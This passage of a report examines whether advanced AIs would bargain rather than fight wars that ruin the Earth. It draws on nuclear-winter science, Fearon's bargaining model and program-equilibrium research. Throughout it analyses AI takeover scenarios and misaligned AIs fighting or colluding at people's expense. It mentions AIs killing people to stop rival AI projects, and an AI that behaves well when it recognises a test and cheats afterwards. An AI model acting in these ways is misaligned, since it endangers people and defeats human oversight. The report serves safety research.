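# Would coordination among advanced AIs prevent wars that ruin the Earth, and would it protect people?

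## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

An AI-versus-AI conflict is a fight in which AI systems on opposing sides make the main decisions, whether they act for states, for companies or for goals of their own. No war of this kind has taken place. AI safety researchers discuss it because AIs that planned better than any human might fight in ways that kill bystanders or ruin the air, water and farmland they depend on. Some researchers also expect such AIs to be unusually good at making and keeping agreements. This expectation leads to a hopeful argument that very able AIs would settle their disputes by bargaining, which would keep the Earth fit to live on and leave people better off.

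In this report, advanced AI means a system that matches or exceeds the best human experts at planning, research and negotiation, and that can act on its own over long periods. Much of the literature instead uses the terms AGI (artificial general intelligence) or superintelligence, which means a system far more capable than any person. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers intended, whether or not it is hostile to people. In a takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them. A takeover might leave one AI in charge, or several that then have to deal with each other.

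Coordination means reaching and keeping agreements that leave every party better off than acting alone. For example, the owners of two corner shops on the same street might both prefer to close at eight, because late hours only shift customers between them. But an owner who closes at eight alone loses the evening trade, so both stay open until midnight. An agreement to close early would help them both, provided each could trust the other to keep it. A war that both sides would have made concessions to avoid is the same kind of failure, with far greater harm. *Collective Action Problems*, part of the AI Safety Book textbook, applies this reasoning, in which rational self-interest produces a result nobody wanted, to states, AI developers and AI systems themselves.

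*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in a setting where people would rather they competed. It matters here because AIs could successfully coordinate on a peace that came at people's expense, much as companies in a cartel cooperate at their customers' expense.

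Habitability means that the Earth has what people need to live: breathable air, tolerable temperatures, water, food, and the ecosystems that sustain them. This is a stricter standard than human survival, because a few thousand people could survive in sealed shelters on an Earth that was no longer habitable.

The AI agents that Hammond and colleagues described in 2025 were some way from this situation. Groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, and most worked in tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to commanders in battle, but when an agent advises a commander, a person still decides whether to fight. Agents have become more capable since then, so the gap may now be smaller.

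### The claim in four steps

The hopeful argument is easier to examine in pieces:

1. War between advanced AIs is a serious danger to people.
2. Advanced AIs are able to avoid such a war by coordinating.
3. Avoiding the war keeps the Earth habitable.
4. People benefit.

Each step of the argument can fail while the others hold. AI wars might turn out to be short and nearly bloodless, with hacking and manoeuvre followed by a quick surrender. Coordination would then save few lives, even if the rest of the argument were true. Or the wars might be as terrible as feared, and the AIs might want a settlement but fail to find one, or find one and break it.

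Peace might also fail to protect the planet, since war is only one way of ruining it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI society developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill a great many people incidentally. Two AIs could divide the continents between them, respect the border, and each fill its half with industry that no human could live beside.

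Even if the Earth stayed habitable, the AIs might kill people for reasons unrelated to war, for instance to stop them from building a competing AI. Whether people benefit from peace among AIs also depends on the comparison, which in this argument is war among AIs. People could fare much better under that peace than under such a war, but still worse than if nobody had built the AIs.

### Who the parties might be

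The AIs might serve rival states. Two governments could each hand military planning to a system that does exactly what its government wants. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning AI agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict if the interests of those actors diverge. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers this situation. Its author found none of the remedies that readers proposed workable, but still concluded that people could survive superintelligences controlled by a few governments, as long as the number of superintelligences stayed small.

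The AIs might instead serve rival companies. Commercial rivals do not normally go to war, so expecting them to fight requires an extra assumption. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, supplies one in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He expects whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence to gain unprecedented military and economic advantages. If he is right, falling behind would put a company and its home government in military as well as economic danger.

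Misaligned AIs, which pursue goals of their own, could also fight each other. They might come from different laboratories or the same one, and might become rivals only after a takeover, when people have already lost power. These situations can overlap. A government's faithful AI might face a misaligned one, or a government might wrongly believe that its AI is faithful.

Who can approve an agreement depends on whom the AIs act for. If they act for governments or companies, at least some people can refuse terms or insist that the terms protect them, though those people may be only a cabinet or a board. Misaligned AIs, which answer to no one, need no human approval. A person could therefore accept that AIs serving states would make a peace that people share in, and reject the same conclusion for misaligned AIs.

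### Why the claim needs several AIs of comparable strength

Peace requires at least two parties that can hurt each other. If one AI can disarm all the others before they can resist, it has no rival to make peace with, and what happens to people depends on that AI's goals.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a small model of when this would happen. They suppose that the first power-seeking AI knows it is the first, and that it will attack every potential rival as soon as it can, since a rival might later block its plans. They define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers an opponent who has not put up a defence in time. The outcome depends on three durations: L, the lag between the start of the first AI's rise and the start of the second's; A, the time the first AI needs to plan and carry out its attack; and D, the time the second needs to prepare its defence.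 Both AIs also need time T before they can attack or defend at all, and they assume T is the same for both.

Counting from the start of the first AI's rise, the attack can come at T + A, and the defence is ready at L + T + D. T appears on both sides and drops out. One AI therefore ends up alone whenever

A < L + D

The inequality favours the attacker, because a defender that works just as fast still loses if it starts late. The chance of a single winner differs widely between two of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, which give all times in the same unit, with some uncertainty around each figure. With a lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner is practically certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the defence is ready at about 18, long before the attack, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 percent.

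Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that nobody knows the real values, but their provisional reasoning suggests that a single winner is fairly likely. Much of that reasoning comes from cybersecurity. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, so the attack will succeed. A defender can expect to hold out only if it has the resources to find and fix most of the flaws, so the advantage may shift to the defender as both sides invest more. The lag also shrinks as more projects work on AGI at the same time, because the runner-up is then likely to be close behind.

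The model assumes an attack, which limits its use for assessing the hopeful argument. An AI that could win only by taking heavy losses might prefer to bargain, and the model doesn't include that choice. The model does help clarify what "comparable strength" has to mean. The AIs need not be equally strong, as long as none can defeat the others before they can inflict heavy losses on it.

The hopeful argument applies only to futures in which more than one AI can hold its own, and informed guesses differ on whether that will happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), write in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that it is not obvious. Some breakthrough might let a single AI dominate its competitors, or several AIs might collaborate on one successor to represent their combined goals. Both paths end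 with one AI in charge, but in the second the AIs that build the successor have already coordinated. In the comments on his own post, Soares told Christiano that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thought they disagreed about how hard it is for one AI to gain an advantage so decisive that any fight is short. Another commenter there found several competing groups plausible, but put the chance at no more than 80 percent.

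Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that, on balance, people should hope for a future with several advanced AIs rather than a single winner. If each AI has a ten percent chance of being aligned, a single winner has only a ten percent chance of being aligned, but about ten percent of a large population will take humanity's side. But their view depends on the AIs not fighting for long, because people could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between machines. The case for wanting several AIs therefore rests partly on the coordination that the hopeful argument predicts.

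### Where the main writers stand

The computer engineer Wei Dai has done much to spread the idea behind the second step. He expects AIs to coordinate with each other far more easily than people can, perhaps by merging into a single agent. Christiano is worried about the first step, because he thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The two views are compatible in principle. War can be the most likely of several causes of death and still be unlikely, and if Dai is right about how easily AIs can reach agreement, capable AIs would have the means to remove the danger that worries Christiano most.

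The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, studies why very capable agents might still fight. Jesse Clifton co-wrote the report by Hammond and colleagues while at the Center. That report lists private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments among the causes of failure. On this approach, intelligence alone does not guarantee a settlement.

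Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept that AIs could reach agreements with each other, but they doubt that those agreements would include people. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity, and expects them to cooperate with each other but not with us.

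## How could a war between AIs make the Earth unliveable?

Several wars have made a city or a stretch of countryside unliveable, but none has done this to the whole Earth. Advanced AIs might do so with weapons of mass destruction, by destroying land and infrastructure to keep them from a rival, or by building industry so fast that its heat and pollution kill whatever lives nearby. The evidence for the third is weaker because it rests on an argument and some calculations, whereas climate scientists have simulated nuclear war for forty years, and armies have burned what they could not keep for far longer.

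### Smoke from burning cities

A nuclear explosion kills people nearby through blast, heat and radiation, but most of the danger to everyone else comes from smoke. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), an American research laboratory that works largely on defence, traces this concern to 1983, when Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues simulated a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They concluded that smoke from the resulting fires could chill much of the Earth's surface for months, an effect now known as nuclear winter.

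*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies report ordered by Congress, describes how nuclear explosions could damage the environment. An explosion's heat sets fire to whatever will burn, and its blast starts more fires by breaking buildings and fuel lines. If enough fuel burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot air that draws in wind from every side and carries smoke upwards.

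How much the smoke from a war cools the Earth depends largely on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and contact with the ground typically remove particles within about a week. The stratosphere above it is dry and barely mixes, so particles there last from one to several years and spread around the globe. Black soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which lifts the soot higher. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools and rainfall drops. According to the essay *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, the cooling would begin within weeks and be deepest two to three years after the war.

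Wildfires offer a partial test of this chain. In early 2020, sunlight heated smoke from the Australian bushfires, causing it to rise from 14 to 30 kilometres in about two months. The National Academies committee estimated that roughly a quarter of the particles from those fires reached the stratosphere, although the margin of error was nearly as large as the estimate.

The most complete figures for hunger come from simulations published in 2022, which fed the output of a climate model into models of crops and ocean fisheries. The simulations covered wars between India and Pakistan that put 5 to 47 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and a war between Russia and the United States and its allies that put 150 million tonnes there.

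| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

With 5 million tonnes of soot, the world's main crops yield about 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, they yield around 90 percent fewer calories by the third or fourth year, and the air over farmland cools by almost 15°C at worst. In every case, hunger threatens many more people than the bombs kill.

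The last column depends heavily on how people respond. It assumes that countries stop trading food, that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people, and that everyone who gets food gets just enough to live on. If people shared food equally, ate all the animal feed and wasted nothing, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The simulations leave out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little light, which could increase the food supply. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach crops through a damaged ozone layer, all of which could reduce the supply.

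### How much soot, and how high?

The weakest links in the chain are the amount of soot and its height. For the amount, the National Academies committee multiplies four quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × fraction of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

Researchers disagree most visibly about the last of these. Toon and colleagues, whose work underlies many of the severe forecasts, assumed that each kilogram of fuel burned produces 20 grams of soot. Measurements from burning buildings average under 8 grams, and those from forest fires about half a gram. The committee also doubts the common assumption that every explosion starts a mass fire. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the one that destroyed Hiroshima, yet it burned about a quarter as much area, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn.

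*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan using 100 nuclear weapons and modelled the fires in detail. It made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that all the carbon in the burning fuel turned to soot, though real fires convert far less. Even then, most of the soot stayed low enough for the weather to remove it. Global temperatures changed slightly and briefly, mainly around the Arctic. The National Academies committee adds that with measured soot rates, the climate effect in this simulation would probably have been indistinguishable from natural variation.

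This result casts serious doubt on the worst forecasts for a small war. It is less informative about a large war, in which many more cities would burn, some with far more fuel per block. Newer work doesn't settle the question. Global Village Space's *Scientists outline nuclear winter scenario* describes a study by Yuning Shi's team at Pennsylvania State University in which the air cools by more than 15 degrees, but the study assumes as much as 150 million tonnes of soot, and the amount of soot is what scientists dispute. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* notes that scientists' positions tend to follow those of the institutions they work for, and predicts that the split will widen.

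A rough calculation shows how much the dispute matters. If the estimate of 150 million tonnes assumes a soot rate like Toon's, using the rate measured in burning buildings would divide it by about 2.6, leaving 58 million tonnes. The estimate also assumes a war with 4,400 weapons, while the largest scenario that the National Academies committee considered plausible as a baseline has 2,000. Reducing the soot in proportion gives about 26 million tonnes, close to the case in the table where 1.4 billion people have no food. That would still be a famine worse than any in history. If smoke from dense cities stays as low as it did in the Los Alamos simulation, the total could fall much further, and the famine might not be that severe.

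None of this research is about AI, but the smoke would behave the same way whoever ordered the launch. AIs might change the number of weapons and the choice of targets. An AI serving a nuclear state could have an arsenal from the start, while a misaligned one would have to seize or build its own. Because AIs don't eat, a famine would harm them mainly by depriving them of the people who work for them, though the explosions would also destroy machines they need.

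Engineered pathogens would threaten human survival more than the Earth's habitability. A disease that spreads from person to person can kill without any cities burning, far from the fighting and long after it ends. It would leave the air, the water and most farmland as they were. An AI that wanted a rival's factories intact, but not the people who ran them, might see that as an advantage.

### Destroying what a rival wants

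As an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in early 1991, the retreating troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Firefighters needed until November to put them all out. Iraq could no longer keep the oil, so it lost almost nothing by burning it, and the fires deprived Kuwait of income and the coalition of a clean victory.

The same reasoning can apply to any asset that a side expects to lose. Take two AIs whose interests are completely opposed, so that whatever one gains hurts the other equally. One of them holds a power station worth V and has a probability p of keeping it. Leaving it standing is worth

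pV − (1 − p)V

to that AI, and destroying it is worth zero. It does better to destroy the station whenever p is below one half. Iraq's chance of keeping the wells was close to zero by the time the troops lit them. Harm to bystanders does not enter the sum at all, unless the AI happens to care about it or someone can punish it afterwards. Rivals are rarely so completely opposed, and an AI that could trade the station for something else would have a reason to spare it.

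The damage in Kuwait was severe but mostly regional. Before the war, Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia. The smoke did make the daytime sky as dark as night over parts of the Gulf, and temperatures beneath it fell by several degrees. But measurements from research aircraft showed that most of it stayed within the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere, and Sagan later acknowledged that little had reached the stratosphere and that Asia had avoided the disruption. On the ground, unburned oil formed lakes in the desert, and oil that Iraqi forces released into the Gulf polluted hundreds of kilometres of coast.

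Sceptics of nuclear winter can fairly cite this failed forecast, since it came from one of the scientists who proposed the idea. But it isn't decisive, because fires at several hundred wells spread over a desert do not merge into a firestorm as fires in a dense city can. The fires are more direct evidence about scorched-earth tactics, since burning one country's main resource, even on that scale, did not come near to making the planet unliveable.

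In a war between AIs, the obvious targets would be data centres, chip factories, power stations, mines, and the ports and grids that connect them. People depend on many of these too. A city whose electricity fails for months loses its water pumps, its refrigeration and most of its medical care, and a country that cannot make or import fertiliser grows less food the following year. Such attacks on several continents at once could kill enormous numbers of people without much changing the air or climate.

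Scorched-earth tactics would threaten the Earth's habitability only if an AI wanted to deny its rival a resource that was part of the natural environment. If the rival still relied on human workers, the AI might target their farmland and drinking water. If the rival ran on solar power, smoke in the upper atmosphere would weaken it and also starve people. Both cases are speculative, and the smoke would hurt the attacker too unless it had another source of energy.

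### Building as fast as possible

The remaining danger is that the two sides could make the Earth unliveable unintentionally. Christiano, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, expects the by-products of rapid industrial growth to ruin the climate. He finds this much more plausible than an AI enclosing the sun to capture its energy.

He doesn't say which by-products he means, but waste heat alone would be enough. People use about 20 terawatts of power today, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nearly all the power that machines use ends up as heat. If AIs added 12,000 terawatts from nuclear fusion or another source that doesn't depend on sunlight, the planet would have to warm by about 6°C to shed the extra 10 percent of heat, not counting any further warming from melting ice or extra water vapour. Going from 20 to 12,000 terawatts takes a little over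 nine doublings, which is about nine years for an economy that doubles every year and about nine months for one that doubles every month. Growth could continue past that point, and each further doubling would add more heat than all the earlier ones together.

Capable AIs would foresee this, and Christiano thinks they would lose very little by holding back. He guesses that keeping the Earth liveable enough for people to survive would slow development by closer to a month than a year, which is a minuscule loss compared with everything an AI civilisation could eventually reach in space. On the view he attributes to MIRI, which he finds implausible, growth would be so fast that the delay would be only days or hours.

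A delay of a few days hardly changes the total resources that AIs can obtain, but in a war between them, the faster side may take a much larger share. An AI fighting a rival of similar strength may therefore build as fast as it can, take land and materials from people, and ignore the damage.

An example shows how large the penalty might be. Two AIs control economies of equal size that grow exponentially at the same rate. One of them pauses for a month to protect the climate and the other keeps building. Afterwards both grow as before, so the gap that opened during the pause never closes. The share of the AI that paused is

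1 / (1 + 2^(length of pause ÷ doubling time))

If economies double every year, the rival grows by about 6 percent during the month, and the paused AI's share falls from 50 percent to about 48.6 percent. If they double every month, the rival doubles in size and the paused AI's share falls to about 33 percent. If both pause together, their shares stay at 50 percent and each loses only a month of growth.

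So the incentive to race depends on how fast the economies grow. If they double every year, an AI that cared even slightly about people might accept losing 1.4 percentage points. Holding back would lose it a third of everything it would otherwise have had if they doubled every month. A delay of just three days would lose it that much only if economies doubled every three days, or if being slightly smaller carried some further penalty.

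The example assumes that each AI ends up with resources in proportion to the size of its economy, but a real war might not work that way. If a small lead is enough to win outright, even a brief pause could be fatal, and the pressure to race is much stronger than in the example. If defence is much easier than attack, a smaller AI could hold its half of the territory against a larger one and would have little reason to hurry. The example also leaves out the possibility that an AI wants to pause but keeps building out of fear, because it can't tell whether its rival has stopped.

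### Is a long war likely enough to matter?

Christiano ranked conflict between powerful AIs as the most likely way for humanity to die following a takeover. Second, he put killings by relatively weak AIs during the takeover, either to carry out threats or because they could not make people harmless in any other way. He considered this nearly the same problem, since in both cases an AI is under too much pressure from a fight to be careful. His third cause was AIs with goals that leave no room for people, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He thought it less likely that an AI would kill everyone just because it was indifferent to them and wanted their resources. The ranking is an informed guess, and Christiano said that he had not thought about the question very much.

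If Soares is right that one AI would probably win quickly, the race to build would have little time to do damage. In the waste-heat example, even an economy that doubles every month takes nine months to complete the nine doublings, so a war that lasted a week would end before the climate changed much.

Soares argues that even after a short war, an AI with no rival left would destroy the biosphere if it cared nothing for living things. He reasons that burning plants and animals for energy would speed it up a little, which could let it reach more distant galaxies before they move out of range. Christiano accepts that this gain exists but calls it a rounding error that even a faint concern for people would outweigh. He thinks that an AI under no pressure might well spare people, so the pressure of war matters enormously to him, whereas Soares expects an indifferent AI to kill them with or without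 that pressure.

### What could kill billions, and what could kill everyone

Nuclear winter is among the dangers that could kill billions of people. In the 2022 simulations, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the study would still have enough food to live, even with 150 million tonnes of soot. In most countries fewer than a quarter of people would survive the second year, but Australia could still grow enough wheat to feed its people, and New Zealand would suffer less than most. The smoke would clear, and the worst of the cold would be over in roughly a decade. The National Academies committee mentions the possibility that spreading snow and ice could reflect enough sunlight to keep the planet cold long after the smoke had gone, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is.

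Scorched-earth tactics could also kill billions if AIs destroyed power and supply networks across the world. They would be unlikely to kill everyone, because some communities grow their own food and depend little on distant machines. It is less clear whether a pathogen would leave survivors. Remote islands and isolated groups have escaped past epidemics, but a determined attacker could release more than one disease or send machines to find the survivors.

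Extinction becomes much more likely when the damage is global and does not stop. Unchecked industrial growth causes this kind of damage because its heat spreads around the whole planet and the factories keep running after the war is won. At that point, an AI no longer needs to grow quickly to win, so if people were still alive and it cared about them at all, it could slow down.

One commenter on Soares's post roughly estimated a 50 percent chance that AI kills more than 99 percent of people after a misaligned takeover, and a two-thirds chance that it then kills the rest, which makes the chance of extinction about one in three. These odds cover every cause of death, not just war, and the commenter later judged both outcomes notably less likely. Even by the original figures, some people would survive in a third of the cases where almost everyone else died. Those survivors would still need an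 Earth they could live on, and a war that killed 99 percent of people with disease would leave them a much more liveable one than a war that killed as many with heat.

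## Why would capable AIs prefer a deal, and how could they make it hold?

An AI that goes to war loses machines, energy and time even if it wins, and the factories it captures may be in ruins. If both sides could foresee how the war would end, they would do better to accept that result without fighting and share what the war would have destroyed.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon built a model on this observation to explain why states fight at all. He assumed that each state is rational and acts as a single agent, which may describe an advanced AI better than it describes a government.

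### The deals that beat war

Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want a prize worth 100, such as the world's chip factories, and can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, whoever wins. A can expect 100p − a from fighting, so it will refuse any settlement that gives it less. B can expect 100(1 − p) − b, so it will refuse any settlement that gives A more than 100p + b. Both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

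100p − a and 100p + b

These settlements make up the bargaining range.

If p is 0.7, a is 10 and b is 15, war is worth 60 to A and 15 to B, so both do better with any split that gives A between 60 and 85. If they settle on 72 for A and 28 for B, A gains 12 compared with fighting and B gains 13. Those gains add up to 25, which equals a + b, their combined losses from war.

The width of the range depends on how much the two sides would lose by fighting, not on who is stronger. If p were 0.8, the range would run from 70 to 95. B would have to accept a worse deal, but the range would be just as wide.

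The example treats a certain 50 as equal to an even chance of 100 or nothing. An AI that preferred the certain 50 would be less willing to gamble on war, so the range of acceptable deals would be wider. Fearon likens a leader who would rather take the gamble to a compulsive gambler, and doubts that many such leaders have existed. An AI's taste for risk would depend on its goals, so his point is less reassuring about AIs than about heads of state.

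### Overconfidence and cheap wars

The two sides may disagree about A's chance of winning. Suppose A puts it at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.7. With the same costs as before, A now insists on at least 70, and B will still give up as much as 85, so they can agree on any amount in between.

Now make the war cheaper, so that it costs A only 2 and B only 3. A insists on 78, B offers at most 73, and no split satisfies them both. A deal exists only if

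100 × (A's estimate of p − B's estimate of p) < a + b

In both cases, the disagreement about who would win is worth 10. Peace holds when the two sides' combined losses from war would be 25, and fails when they would be 5. Hacking, disposable robots and other weapons that let AIs fight with smaller losses would therefore mean that a smaller error about who would win could lead to war.

As with scorched-earth tactics, harm to bystanders affects this calculation only if the AIs care about it. Suppose the war in which the AIs lose only 2 and 3 would also ruin harvests and kill a billion people. If neither AI minds, the war goes ahead. If each AI counts those deaths as a loss of just 4, their losses rise to 6 and 7, and they can settle on anything that gives A between 74 and 77. A slight concern for people could therefore be enough to prevent the war.

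Human leaders also sometimes enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon left such leaders out of his model, though he thought they were very important in practice. A misaligned AI might be an extreme case of such a leader. An AI that faithfully served a government would give citizens' deaths as much weight as the government did.

The size of the prize also matters, because the model measures losses from war relative to it. If two AIs were competing for everything a civilisation could eventually reach in space, each might lose less than 1% of the prize's value by wrecking the Earth. Even a small disagreement about who would win could then rule out a deal, so a deal would depend heavily on whether the AIs can agree on the odds.

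### Finding out how strong a rival is

Two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of an uncertain event. If A and B disagree about who would win a war, at least one of them must have private information, meaning something the other doesn't know, such as how many drones it has or how long it is willing to fight. Sharing this information could spare both sides the losses of a war, but according to Fearon, each side gains by lying about it.

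Suppose both AIs agree that p is 0.7 and that war would cost A 10. A doesn't know what war would cost B, but thinks that 5 and 25 are equally likely. A can make one demand, which B must accept or fight. If A demands 75, B will accept in either case. If A demands 95, B will accept only if its cost is 25, and otherwise they will fight, which is worth 60 to A. Demanding 95 is therefore worth 77.5 on average, so a rational A demands 95, and half the time the result is war. B can't prevent this by announcing its cost, because it would claim 5 whether or not that was true. *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke's 1999 reply to Fearon, argues that conditions of this kind are necessary for war but not sufficient, which makes explaining a particular war like explaining why a coin landed heads up.

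Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russia's leaders were confident that they would win easily and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence on the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But it could not convey this to Russia, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining the Japanese plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

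AIs might have a better option than talking, because an AI is software and can give a rival a copy of itself. The rival could run the copy through thousands of staged crises to see when it gives in, or examine its internal workings. If A could learn how much a war would really hurt B, it would demand 75 or 95, depending on the answer, and B would accept. A's average result would rise from 77.5 to 85, and B would be no worse off.

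But inspection can expose secrets that help an attacker. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that is stronger than its neighbour believes and has a weak point in one of two places. The neighbour would gain by striking the right place but lose more by striking the wrong one, so it strikes neither while it has to guess. Inspectors who came to measure the country's strength would also find the weak point, so the country keeps them out. The neighbour goes on underestimating it, and the two go to war even though an honest inspection was possible.

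Their remedy is to make disclosure conditional on a promise. The country reveals its information only if the neighbour has already committed to offer a fair split and not exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents able to make such conditional promises can always reach some stable arrangement that wastes nothing, even if each starts with secrets. But the agents may not settle on one, because there may be several such arrangements and each side may hold out for a different one.

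One proposal is for each AI to place a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment, where the copies can read each other completely. The copies then report only what their owners' promises allow, and if one tries to send out anything else, the environment erases itself. The AIs don't have to trust a human or machine referee, but they do have to trust the seal, which an AI that is good at breaking into computers might be able to break.

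### Keeping a promise when cheating pays

Perfect information would not end all wars. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that after a few years of civil war the two sides usually know each other's strength well, yet many such wars continue for a decade. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted. In cases like these, both sides may see a settlement that is better than war, but at least one can't trust the other to keep it.

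Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. They can't build trust through experience either, because the first betrayal would be fatal.

A large advantage to striking first puts AIs in the same position. Suppose the costs are still 10 and 15, but A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks by surprise and 0.6 if B does. A will be tempted to strike if it gets less than 70, and B will be tempted if A gets more than 75, so the range of stable settlements shrinks from 25 to 5. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, A needs at least 80 but B will be tempted to strike if A gets more than 65, so every possible settlement gives at least one of them a reason to attack. The problem could be severe in cyberwar,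 where the attacker may know of a flaw that the defender hasn't found.

A shift in power can have the same effect even if surprise doesn't matter. Suppose the prize yields 100 a year for ten years. In a war, A would lose 10 and B would lose 15, whoever won, and the winner would collect everything from then on. A's chance of winning is 50 percent this year but will be 90 percent from next year. If B fights now, it can expect 485, which is half of 1,000, minus 15. If it waits, A can offer it next year only what it would get by fighting then, which is 10 percent of the remaining 900, minus 15, or 75. Even if A gave B all of this year's 100, B would end up with only 175, so it attacks now. An even split every year would have given each side 500, which is more than either expects from the war, but A can't credibly promise to stick to that split once it is stronger.

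Powell traces several kinds of war, including surprise attacks and fights over territory that would make its owner stronger, to the possibility of large, rapid shifts in power. This is a worry for AIs because a research breakthrough might change the balance between them in weeks. States have sometimes eased the problem by giving away part of their new strength. In classical European diplomacy, the great powers expected a country that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. An AI about to open a huge data centre could similarly offer its rival some of the computing power, provided the rival could check that the offer was real.

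### Programs that read each other

Computer scientists have studied a more direct way to make promises binding. They usually test it on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. Two rational players who play only once will normally both cheat.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it moves. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else, because any change makes the other program cheat. The commitment is credible because the code that each program reads is the code that will run.

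This rule demands an exact match, so one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces a more flexible version to two papers from 2014, one of them co-written by Yudkowsky and Christiano. In this version, each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Each program's choice therefore depends on a proof about the other's, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows how both can find the proof they need. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so the programs find the proof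 and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different styles.

A simpler design by Caspar Oesterheld needs no proofs. With a small probability, say 1 percent, his program cooperates no matter what. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends when one of them cooperates unconditionally, after about 100 steps on average. That cooperation then passes back up the chain. Against a program that always cheats, his program cooperates only 1 percent of the time.

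DiGiovanni and Clifton extended Oesterheld's design to players who have private information. A program that knew it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation to look trustworthy, then cheat in the real game. To prevent this, their version hides from each program how deep it is in the chain of simulations. Real AIs would need a similar safeguard, because an AI that could recognise a test could behave well during it and cheat afterwards.

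These results prove that binding promises are possible between programs that can read each other, but an AI could show its rival one program and run its weapons with another. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem, which the mathematics does not solve. Solving it requires physical control over the machines, or at least a reliable way to see what they are running.

### Prizes that cannot be divided

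So far we have assumed that the prize can be split in any proportion. If it could only go whole to one side, there might be no settlement that both sides prefer to war. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars, because disputes usually involve several issues, and one side can compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere. The two sides can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to avoid wars over which family would get each construction contract.

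In the opening example, A and B could hold a lottery that gave A a 70 percent chance of the whole prize. Each would have the same chance as in a war, and neither would suffer the damage of fighting. But if A lost, it could still attack, and a war would still be worth 60 to it. Its overall chance of getting the prize would then be 91 percent, since it would win the lottery 70 percent of the time and the war in 70 percent of the remaining cases. B would expect this and refuse to take part. Powell concludes that the problem with indivisible prizes is really one of commitment, because there is always a lottery that both sides prefer to war, and the only obstacle is that they can't make the loser accept the result.

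Two AIs could easily draw a random number fairly. Each could choose a secret number, publish an encrypted version that it couldn't later change, and then reveal the number. The sum of the two numbers would decide the winner. For the result to hold, whoever controlled the prize would have to hand it over automatically.

### Replacing both rivals with a joint successor

The tools described so far leave both rivals in place, and either might later find a way to cheat. They could instead design a new AI together to carry out their agreement, then let it replace them both. This joint successor would control the weapons and whatever the rivals had been competing for, so neither could go back on the deal once the handover was complete.

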